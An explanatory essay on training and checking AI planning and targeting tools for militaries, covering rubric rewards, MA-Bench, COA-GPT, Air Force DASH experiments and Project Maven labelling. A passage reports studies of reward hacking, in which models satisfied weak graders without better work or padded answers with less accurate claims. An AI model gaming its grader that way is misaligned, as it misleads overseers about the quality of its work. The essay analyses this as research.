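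In the large chatbot projects, evaluators agreed with each other or with the researchers in 63 to 77 percent of cases. Developers mostly treated the disagreements as noise, so "the majority wins", as Casper and colleagues put it.

Later work has explained the problem of disagreement more precisely and offered partial remedies. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked whether the usual training at least satisfies a divided group on average. They point out that a single reward model describes a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but who may resemble nobody. They measured the damage by dividing the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average satisfaction the trained policy does achieve. In the worst cases, this ratio grows exponentially with how closely people's choices follow their preferences, and it can have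 no upper limit if developers choose the pairs for comparison badly.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does much better. It looks for a policy that no rival could beat in a head-to-head vote. Its worst case grows only linearly, and no method that learns from a single comparison per person can guarantee a better one. But with only two plans and a 70–30 split, Nash learning also favours the bridge assault. It protects the group's average satisfaction but doesn't ensure that the commander hears the minority's plan.

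Other researchers no longer try to represent everyone's preferences with a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two families of method. In one, developers learn separate rewards for groups or individuals, which could in principle match a planning model to one chosen decision-maker. In the other, the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each plan, which distinguishes a plan that everyone finds acceptable from one that people disagree about. Either would help a military supplier, but someone still has to decide what the planning model should do when people disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the argument that combining preferences is a decision about values, so no method of doing it is neutral.

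These difficulties can arise even when the evaluators are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses that language models had given to invented messages about mental health. The raters had similar training and used the same detailed scoring guide, but their agreement on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers usually treat 0.40 as a bare minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal.

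Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Each was consistent, but the average of their ratings matched none of their approaches. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreement and learn from it. Three raters are few, and psychiatrists are not planners, but the finding is a concern for military planning too. Officers also belong to schools of thought, which are likely to disagree about the most consequential parts of a plan, such as how much risk to accept.

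Comparing two outputs is only one way to teach a machine. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and found that people also teach by demonstrating, correcting, rating and commenting. They call pairwise comparison a very limited form of feedback. If an officer prefers a plan that uses the ford because the bridge must survive, a comparison records only his preference, while a checklist also lets him give the reason.

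### Checklists as rewards

Teachers and examiners have long used checklists of this kind, called rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their new use as a training reward, which makes reinforcement learning possible for work that no program can check.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, showed how to do it in medicine and science. One of their questions concerns a patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The textbook formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but a doctor would safely give about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula correctly, another 5 for recommending the smaller dose, and 4 for explaining why, with several lesser items. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and another language model checks them against the rubric. The reward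 is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

reward = (sum of the weights of the requirements met) / (sum of all the weights)

Anyone in a headquarters could read a rubric for the river crossing and object to it, but they could hardly do that with a reward model made of billions of numbers.

On a test built from doctors' own criteria, a model trained on simple marks out of ten scored 23.9 percent, while one trained with rubrics written by physicians scored 34.8 percent. Rubrics written by a language model did about as well, at 35.9 percent, when that model had a trusted reference answer to work from. Without one, the score fell to 32.0 percent. So expert knowledge helped, but the experts did not have to write the rubrics themselves. Military planners have less scope to generate rubrics this way, because they have no reference answers for future wars.

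In these experiments, the best results came when the grading model read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, without adding up fixed weights. That mark is harder to trace, and the grader instead of the expert decides how to weigh the criteria against each other. The rubrics also included pitfalls, which describe mistakes to avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls that a language model had written, the score did not change. They suspect that anticipating how an answer will go wrong takes human intuition and experience of the field. If so, a supplier of planning AI that has only a few hours of a veteran's time should perhaps have the veteran write pitfalls.

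A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways this happens, one of which is inaccurate grading. They trained a model with a weak grader and had three much stronger models check the results. Of the medical requirements that the weak grader newly credited, all three stronger models rejected 39 percent early in training and 65 percent by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, a weak grader might pass a river plan that names a reserve but doesn't specify when to commit it.

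The other way can occur even when the grader is good. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such a case, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions, while judges without one preferred the answers from before training on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. The model had learned to write longer answers with many claims, which Mahmoud and colleagues found were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

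Researchers have started to work on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective checklists before training begins. Dropping items at random cannot help with requirements that nobody wrote down, which are probably the main concern in military planning.

### MA-Bench, a checklist for military planning

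*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to write down what a good piece of operational planning contains. It is a test, not a training method, but its rubrics have the same form as those developers use as rewards. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI, the American company where the teams behind *Rubrics as Rewards* and the study of reward hacking also worked. Scale AI sells planning software to the armed forces, which the paper does not mention, so it has a commercial interest in how its customers measure such software. However, none of the models tested is its own.

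The test covers mission analysis, the second step of the Joint Planning Process. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises that use real countries and geography. For each crisis, a model receives ten to twelve documents of the kind a staff would get, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's initial guidance. By design, some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model must then write a mission analysis brief of at most 3,000 words, covering subjects including tasks, limits, assumptions, risks and upcoming decisions.

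In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. Washington has also told the staff to prepare plans for regime change, but only as a contingency. If the two become mixed up, the protective operation looks like the start of an invasion, which is how Havana, Moscow and Beijing want to portray it. A good brief covers this tension, although the staff have no explicit written instruction to include it.

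The experts turned such expectations into 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, with 74 to 170 for each scenario. Each requirement covers a single point and cites doctrine or the documents, and someone who has read only the brief can check it. The experts also marked whether a staff would find the answer in a single document, combine several facts to reach it, or have to infer it because it appears nowhere.

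Every item has a weight. A critically important requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. Other items name specific mistakes, such as presenting an intelligence assessment of moderate confidence as an established fact. A brief loses 5 points for a detrimental mistake and 9 for a critically detrimental one. The score is

S = (weights of requirements met − weights of mistakes made) / (total weight of all requirements)

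The denominator does not include the mistakes, so a perfect brief scores 1 and a blank page scores 0. A brief with enough mistakes can score below zero.

Suppose a rubric for the river crossing has three items. A brief earns 9 points for stating that the road bridge must survive and 5 for identifying the need for bridging equipment, but loses 9 for treating an unconfirmed report that the ford is passable as fact.

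| Brief | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both requirements, no mistake | (9 + 5) / 14 | 1.00 |
| Meets both requirements, makes the mistake | (9 + 5 − 9) / 14 | 0.36 |
| Mentions only the bridge, makes the mistake | (9 − 9) / 14 | 0.00 |
| Blank page | 0 / 14 | 0.00 |

The critical mistake cancels the critical success, so the third brief scores the same as a blank page. A commander might well consider the third brief worse, because following it could put a column in deep water, whereas a blank page would mean the staff had to go back to work.

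In the real test, a critical mistake counts for much less because the rubrics are long. The requirements in a scenario are worth about 720 points on average, so one critical mistake lowers the score by a little over 0.01. The researchers define a critically detrimental item as one that "partial credit must not offset", yet meeting two important requirements is enough to offset it. They seem aware of this problem. They publish the number of mistakes separately because a single one may matter more to a commander than it does in the score.

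### What the models missed

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty language models. The best, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, counting the mistakes it avoided, for a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 scored 0.54, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51, and the weakest model scored 0.30. With only ten scenarios, the margin of error is about ±0.08, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

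The models did worse the further they had to go beyond the documents. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answers were in one document, 49 percent of those that needed synthesis and 33 percent of those that needed inference. Every model showed the same pattern. Scores varied by subject in a similar way. Briefs met 72 percent of the requirements on what the force must and must not do, which higher headquarters usually spells out, but only 31 percent of those on the information the commander would need for later decisions.

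At least six in ten failures were plain omissions, and very few were false statements. One Gulf Guardian brief cited the right paragraph three times but wrote "willing regional partners" where the document named seven governments. A reader checking the citations would have found nothing wrong, but a staff officer told to call the embassies would not have known which ones. The same brief listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and proposed releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

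Some of the omissions came from the word limit. Without it, the models' scores rose by 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.70, the best result of all. The limit is fair, since deciding what to leave out is part of a staff's job, but the lower scores partly reflect poor priorities rather than a lack of knowledge. More computing time for reasoning made little difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower because its provider's safety filter cut off nine of its fifty briefs.

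Each brief also contained between three and five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, although it ranked fifth on the overall score. A headquarters more concerned about confident errors than omissions might prefer it to the top-scoring model.

The researchers scored no human-written briefs for comparison with the models' briefs, because a planning team needs a week or more to produce one. A good staff might meet 60 percent of the requirements under the same word limit, or 90 percent. Experts also didn't read whole briefs alongside the documents and judge which were better, so nobody has yet confirmed that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

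### Four planners and a model that grades

A language model, GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs using the rubric, without access to the documents. To find out whether it graded as an expert would, the researchers asked four planners with formal training in joint planning to grade a sample of ten briefs by hand. Each planner judged all ten briefs on nineteen requirements, giving 190 verdicts per planner.

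The planners agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). They split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts. On the rest, the grading model agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Adding it to the panel as a fifth member left the kappa almost unchanged at 0.41. The researchers conclude that it grades like another credentialed planner. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because they also used this sample to choose the grading model and its instructions. Two models from other companies matched the planners less well but ranked the tested models in nearly the same order.

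The grading was least reliable on critical mistakes, and a commander would probably look at the count of those first. For critically detrimental items, the kappa between the model and the planners' majority was only 0.21. Taken at face value, the verdicts mean that the planners found the mistake in 9 percent of cases and the model found it in 45 percent. Confusing wording explains some of this, since a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers corrected thirteen items before the main test.

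The planners also disagreed only about whether a brief met a requirement that somebody else had written, with the conditions for passing spelled out. Other experts had already decided, when they wrote and reviewed the rubric, whether it was the right requirement and whether it deserved 9 points or 5. The rubric records only what they agreed to include, so the score doesn't show any disagreements they had. A majority vote among officers at least leaves a record that 30 of them objected.

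If a developer used these rubrics as a reward, those decisions would affect every plan the model wrote. About 87 percent of the points in MA-Bench reward a brief for including something, which is close to the share in the medical rubrics that led a model to pad its answers. Longer briefs scored better once the researchers lifted the word limit. Training with these rubrics would therefore need to keep the limit, and experts would need to read whole briefs without the checklist to see whether they were getting better.

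## Correcting a machine's plan during planning

A staff officer who finds a fault in a machine's draft needs a better draft within minutes, and nobody can retrain a model that quickly. If the planner is a language model, she can type in what is wrong and ask again. Her correction leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text, exactly as they were. Only the text that the model responds to has changed:

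first draft: y₁ ~ π(y | x)

second draft: y₂ ~ π(y | x, y₁, c)

Here x is the original request, y₁ is the first draft and c is the officer's correction. The symbol ~ means that the model draws a plan from the probabilities written after it, and the policy π is the same in both lines. Engineers call this in-context learning, although the model does not retain the correction. In a new conversation, it is as likely to make the same mistake as before unless someone copies the correction into the request.

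It is sometimes useful for the model not to retain a correction. The captain at the river crossing removed the ford from the plan because it had rained heavily upstream, and the water may be low again by the next operation. But if the model keeps putting the bridging vehicles at the back of the column, every headquarters that uses it has to notice and correct the same fault again.

### Two corrections to COA-GPT

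The Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner, COA-GPT, relies entirely on in-context learning. Goecks and Waytowich built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, and gave the model no further military training. The prompt includes a short passage of doctrine that names six forms of manoeuvre (such as envelopment and frontal attack), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, with hardly any explanation of when to use each. It also requires the model to explain why each course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others.

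The staff then adds the mission, the position of four bridges and a list of every unit on both sides. Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a short description and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A unit can move to a point, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The software draws these commands as arrows on a map. A person writes a comment on the plan, and the model produces a new version.

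In the experiment, the first comment to the model was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." The second was an instruction to send the scout unit alone to hold the northern bridge, divide all the other units except the aircraft into two groups, and send both groups towards the enemy's artillery.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times in the TigerClaw scenario, for 50 simulated battles per version. The scoring described earlier gives equal points for crossing the riverbed, destroying an enemy unit and keeping a friendly one. Even without comments, the version that worked from text alone scored higher on average than the models trained by reinforcement learning. Comments raised the average further and made the scores more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert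 who played the scenario 15 times.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the trained models did, and the comments did not fix the problem. The researchers suspect this is because COA-GPT gives each unit only one order. The unit follows that order until the battle ends, even if it is driving into an ambush, whereas the trained models and the human could give new orders throughout. The human lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones.

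With two short comments, the person had given all 16 units a task: two aircraft against the enemy aircraft, one scout to the bridge, and the other 13 against the artillery. The model only had to decide how to divide the 13. The scores probably became steadier partly because the five plans were now nearly identical and mostly the human's. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can turn a sentence of ordinary English into 16 consistent orders, which earlier planning tools could not easily do. It is weaker evidence that the model and the commander plan better together, because nobody tested how well the same person would have done writing the orders without a draft.

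The researchers also used the same two comments on every draft to compare the versions fairly, but this meant that no commander had to read an unfamiliar plan and work out what was wrong with it. Because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, most of the variation came from differences between the plans, so the 50 battles are closer to five independent trials than to 50.

The 3.4 percent gap is also hard to interpret. The human could react during the battle and COA-GPT could not, so the gap may understate how good its plans were. But the enemy followed a script. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, which suits a plan that never changes. Against an enemy that adapted, a human who could change his orders might have finished much further ahead. Goecks and Waytowich plan to test the system on other terrain and against an enemy with its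 own intentions.

### When a correction becomes training data

Some of the same researchers proposed that the Army develop planning systems that retain corrections and keep learning from the people who use them (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*). A staff could teach such a system by writing instructions, giving demonstrations, correcting or rating a draft, or prohibiting certain actions. The system could also learn from annotated maps, recordings of planning sessions and the reviews that units write after an operation. One purpose is to preserve a headquarters' knowledge when its officers move to their next posting.

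Some evidence from a simpler task suggests that corrections are an effective way to train software. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator in which five drones defend an airport against one attacking drone. A person could take over one or more of the defenders in flight, and the software used the person's actions to train them further. The drones learned faster from these corrections than from complete demonstrations, and the people found correcting less tiring than flying all the drones themselves. However, the people were not experts, and a drone's failure to stop an intruder is clear within minutes, while a planning staff may wait weeks to learn whether a correction was right, or may never find out.

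The simulator's training method includes a term that makes a model prefer what a person did:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Q(s, a) is the model's estimate of the total reward from taking action a in situation s, and a_E is the action the person took. The margin m(a) is zero for the person's action and positive for every other. Suppose a planning model's estimate is 5 for the ford and 4 for the bridge, the captain chooses the bridge, and the margin for the ford is 0.8. The loss is (5 + 0.8) − 4 = 1.8, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss reaches zero only when the estimate for the bridge is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for the ford.

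The formula includes the situation and the captain's choice but not her reason for it. If the description of the situation includes rainfall upstream, the model may learn to avoid fords after heavy rain. Without that detail, it learns to prefer the bridge at every river that otherwise looks like this one. A correction that was right in one case can become a bad general rule, so a system that learns from corrections needs to record why people made them.

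Once a supplier trains a model on the captain's correction, that correction affects plans in every headquarters that uses the model. Madison and colleagues also want planning to adapt to a commander's preferences. A new commander might then inherit a system fitted to the previous one's appetite for risk, even though nobody decided that he should.

Most methods learn from a single person, or combine feedback from several people as if it came from one. Madison and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people with more expertise or a better record, but they list handling conflicting feedback and preserving critical information that only a minority holds as open problems. If the captain rejects the ford and a colonel at the next headquarters up restores it, the staff can settle the matter by discussion or, if necessary, by rank. A learning system needs a rule for how much each correction counts,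 and whoever writes that rule is making a decision about command. Existing methods that learn at several levels usually have only two and accept human feedback at just one of them, while an army has many more levels.

### Machines and staffs in the Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has compared machines and people in a series of experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, most of them from companies, get two weeks to build tools for part of air battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other weapons during a fight. In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said that decisions came seven times faster, as reported in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model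 accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of that gain could come from practice, since the crews had just worked through a similar scenario.

The tasks are much smaller than a joint plan. In the second experiment, in July 2025, the software had to choose the best available weapon for a target. This is one of the 52 choices into which the Air Force divides command and control. Henley, who works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that took part, reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with about the same accuracy.

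Other officials agreed that the machines were much faster but gave different figures. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiment, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the machines produced ten options in eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That makes the machines 120 times faster, with just over three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that they were 16 times faster. The officials may have been describing different tools or measuring different stages of the work, but none of the accounts explains the discrepancy.

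Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 100 a minute, that was more than any crew could read. The tools therefore ranked the solutions according to the commander's intent and the changing situation, so in practice the crew chose from the top of a list. In the Joint Planning Process, the staff compares the options and can argue about how to weight the criteria, but here the software had done most of the comparing before the crew saw the options.

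Many of the options were also unusable. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, though Ohlund said that fixing one algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be bad. Claude gave the example of a tool that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He concluded that a person would have to check the results for the foreseeable future, and added that the developers could not build in enough safeguards in two weeks.

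In the third experiment, in September 2025, the software tools now had to generate whole courses of action, for example by routing a bomber and arranging its refuelling, surveillance and protection. American, Canadian and British operators took part. The tools needed less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

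This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no figure for the other tools, and doesn't say how many plans were judged, who judged them or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Because the simulation could not fully represent weather, the organisers had to add it by hand, announcing closed airfields or delays during the scenario. So the experiment may have done little to test the kind of mistake Claude described after the previous experiment.

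The human score is surprisingly low for professionals, especially since the software had only matched people's accuracy two months earlier. Unfamiliar equipment may be one reason. At the July experiment, which included Navy destroyers, Army missile batteries and satellites, an Air Force sergeant told DefenseScoop that he did not have the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool with information on what a destroyer can do may help such a crew a great deal, but it might help a joint staff less because they can ask a naval officer.

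First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical when the September experiment began, told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If operators use the tools this way, the speed of the first draft matters less than how long a crew takes to find and fix the other 20 percent and how good the corrected plan is. Henley's figures don't cover correction time or the quality of corrected plans.

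In July, developers also sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and changed the software itself in response to their comments. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said that this taught the companies to speak the operators' language. The effect of this advice lasts beyond the exercise, as it would if a model were trained on it, but a programmer has to understand the advice before changing the code. Unlike the formula in the airport simulator, the programmer can ask why an officer dislikes a recommendation.

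In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different developers in a single workflow. The first identified objects, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Captain Adam Sochia said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. Analysis of the data was still under way at the time. Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right on 73 percent of taskings.

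Another DASH took place in July 2026. This time the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or usable plans. The organisers changed the rules of engagement mid-scenario, altering the limits on when forces may use weapons. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people must weigh trade-offs. These problems are closer to operational planning but harder to score. A judge can say whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but two experienced judges may reasonably disagree about whether a plan takes too much risk.

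### Using a simulated enemy to check the plan

If software can produce 100 options a minute, people will want software to check them too. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a planning system from Zhengzhou University in China, does this in two stages. It divides the planning among several language-model agents. One searches for routes, another estimates the likely success, losses and time for each route, and a third writes a timed sequence of actions for bombers and their escorts. A program then checks the plan against fixed rules on resources, timing and the order of actions. It reports any broken rule to the planner, which repairs the draft. This feedback works like a person's comment to COA-GPT, but it comes from a program and covers only faults that someone has already written a rule for.

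In the second stage, the plan runs many times in a simulated air battle against an enemy that reacts. The researchers trained a small language model to predict where the attacking aircraft, especially the bombers, would go, and the air defences act on its predictions. The attacking side has to follow its plan without changes, so the result reflects the plan and not later improvisation. Plans from the full system succeeded in 61 percent of battles, compared with 49 percent for plans from the next best generator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone. Huang and colleagues did not compare either set with plans written by officers.

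The results depended heavily on the choice of enemy. In the easier of two settings, plans by Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded 67 percent of the time when GLM-5, another general-purpose language model, played the defender, but only 4 percent of the time against the specially trained defender. The figures for GLM-5 are all multiples of one third, which suggests that it played only three battles, so the true gap could be much smaller. Still, a commander who saw only the first result might have approved a plan they would have rejected after seeing the second.

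*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect in a simpler experiment. It kept one side's plan fixed in each of 50 invented scenarios and varied how many responses the enemy could choose from. The fixed plans won 92 percent of the simulated battles when the enemy used a single randomly generated response, and 82 percent when it generated eight and used the best. On a separate measure, the plans' advantage fell further when the enemy chose from sixteen responses instead of eight. The scenarios and scores are artificial and no officer judged the plans, so the percentages are not evidence about real operations. But a reported chance of success means little unless the staff knows how many enemy responses the software tried.

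Vidra and colleagues also had simulated critics attack each plan, and the software then added measures to address the criticism. The system selected a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios, but the revisions did not clearly reduce the pressure that the enemy's best response put on the plan. While building the test, they found that one setting, meant to change how a scenario was framed, had no effect on the plans because the software stored it as a label and ignored it. They noticed this when their sensitivity test showed a change of exactly zero. A headquarters could make the same check by telling its planning software that a bridge is down and seeing whether the plan changes.

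Some researchers have gone further and had language models play national leaders. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe simulated crises in which advanced models led opposing states, and report that the models could respond to each other and weigh the risk of escalation. A model can do both and still choose differently from experienced officials. To test for this, researchers would have to give officials and models the same crisis with the same choices and compare their decisions. A staff would want similar evidence before letting a language model play the enemy commander, because an unusually cautious or aggressive model would make some plans look much better than they are.

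Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, stress that a plan depends on the staff's estimate of what the enemy will do, and that a wrong estimate can defeat it. An automated check also depends on assumptions about the enemy. Suppose the supplier checks the river plan in the simulation used to train the model, where enemy reserves never move at night. The night ford will pass every time, because the check repeats the assumption that led the model to propose it. A second simulation built on different officers' advice might catch the mistake, and so might a staff officer who plays the enemy and moves the reserves at night.

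## Analysts' labels and confirmations in targeting systems

To predict how an enemy will respond to a plan, a staff has to know what forces the enemy has and where they are. At the river crossing, some of that information comes from the software that analysts have trained to recognise bridging vehicles, and other analysts check what it finds.

A detection model marks objects in images or video. A ranking model puts places or people in order of how closely they match a description, such as "air-defence site" or "member of an armed group". Both learn from examples that people have labelled, and armies use both to find targets.

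### Labels and thresholds

Suppose analysts go through several thousand images and label each vehicle 1 if it is a bridging vehicle and 0 if it is anything else. The model gives each vehicle a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce a loss such as

loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the analyst's label. If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The formula uses the label, whatever the vehicle really was. If a tired analyst labels a farm trailer as a bridging vehicle, the correct low score produces a loss more than twenty times as large as the mistaken high one, so training pushes the model towards the mistake.

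Someone then chooses a threshold, the score at which the software flags a vehicle for an analyst to check. Suppose there are 10,000 vehicles in the images of the far bank, and 120 of them are bridging vehicles. One model could give these results:

| Threshold | Bridging vehicles flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Bridging vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 9% | 70 |
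| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 290 | 72.5% | 10 |

The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to overlook a bridging vehicle or to bomb a farmer's trailer. An engineer may decide this before a commander is involved, as with the weights in a reward function. Lowering the threshold also produces more errors and leaves less time to find each one. A team with ten hours for the job has six minutes to check each flag at a threshold of 0.8, but only 90 seconds at 0.5.

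When an analyst correctly labels a vehicle, the label identifies it but does not settle whether forces could lawfully strike it or whether they should. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that British targeting doctrine assigns the first question to a legal adviser and the second to a policy adviser.

### Errors that return as confirmed examples

Suppose the team uses the 0.8 threshold. Of the 100 vehicles that the software flags, 20 are not bridging vehicles, and the analysts catch half of these errors, so they reject 10 flags and confirm 90. The engineers add the verdicts to the training data for the next version, where 10 of the 90 vehicles marked as confirmed bridging vehicles are trailers.

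Measuring the software's accuracy by counting confirmations also overstates it. The analysts confirmed 90 of 100 flags, so a supplier using this measure would report 90 percent accuracy, although the true figure is 80 percent.

The damage done by the 10 errors depends on why the analysts missed them. If the analysts were occasionally distracted, the trailers they missed look much like the ones they caught, and the contradictory examples make the model less certain without teaching it any particular mistake. The damage is worse if all 10 trailers were carrying long steel beams, which look like bridge sections from above. The analysts then consistently mistake this kind of trailer for a bridging vehicle, and the model learns to do the same.

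In that case, the next version might stop flagging ordinary trailers, because the analysts rejected them, but keep flagging loaded ones. If the proportions otherwise stay the same, about 89 of its next 100 flags will be bridging vehicles and 11 will be loaded trailers. The analysts will confirm all 100. The software's actual accuracy will have risen from 80 to 89 percent, but the records will show 100 percent, and the analysts will no longer catch any errors. A manager looking for savings could reasonably conclude that the review is unnecessary.

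No analyst looked at the 40 bridging vehicles that scored below the threshold, so the engineers have no verdict showing that the model missed them. To find such cases, a team can review a random sample of the images that the software did not flag. It can also add images with known answers to measure how many errors the analysts catch, or ask a second analyst to judge an image without seeing the flag, since people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. Later evidence, such as a photograph from a low-flying drone, also helps. All of these checks take up analysts' time, which the software was supposed to save.

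### Who taught Maven

The best-known American system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that Google supplied early image-recognition algorithms but did not renew its contract after its employees protested. She said the software company Palantir then built the interface that became the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one screen.

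Military analysts labelled images for Maven, but The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had also used online gig workers. A gig worker can probably outline a lorry as well as an officer can, but telling a bridging vehicle from a loaded trailer takes experience. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs much of Maven's image analysis, announced a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million.

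Manson says analysts in an early trial in Somalia soon stopped using the software. It examined each frame of drone video separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also flagged far too much. Analysts who stop using a detector also stop judging its detections, so nobody can learn from its mistakes.

The project team then sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work alongside the analysts. This person persuaded them to try the software again and to help adjust how they used it. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. This impressed even sceptics on the project, though Manson says the software remained "extremely shonky" for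 years.

Training examples from one place may be of little use in another. When the Pentagon wanted drones that could recognise Chinese warships, the Maven team had to collect a large new set of ship images and retrain its algorithms. Manson reports that the algorithms could identify Chinese destroyers in video demonstrations, but spray on a lens sometimes made them lose track of a ship. The drone makers also preferred their own recognition software, although she understands that they had trained it on much less data.

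Few accuracy figures for Maven are public. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. These figures are hard to interpret without a definition of "correctly identify". In the table above, the software finds 92 percent of the bridging vehicles at the 0.5 threshold, but only 27.5 percent of its flags are correct, and a press report could give either number as its accuracy. There appears to be no comparable public figure for the 2026 war with Iran, and no public account of which field confirmations are added to Maven's training data or who checks them first.

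Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 shows how the software changed the analysts' work. The team building the system counted six points in the decision cycle where a person was involved. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

### From a labelling project to a standard system

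By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organisations, and the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's contract from $480 million to $1.275 billion, according to Ukrainian Military Pages' *U.S. Expands Use of Palantir’s Maven Smart System in Defense* (2025). On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record. DefenseScoop (2026) explains that this status gives the system stable funding. The change was due to take effect by the end of September, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Every US combatant command now uses Maven.

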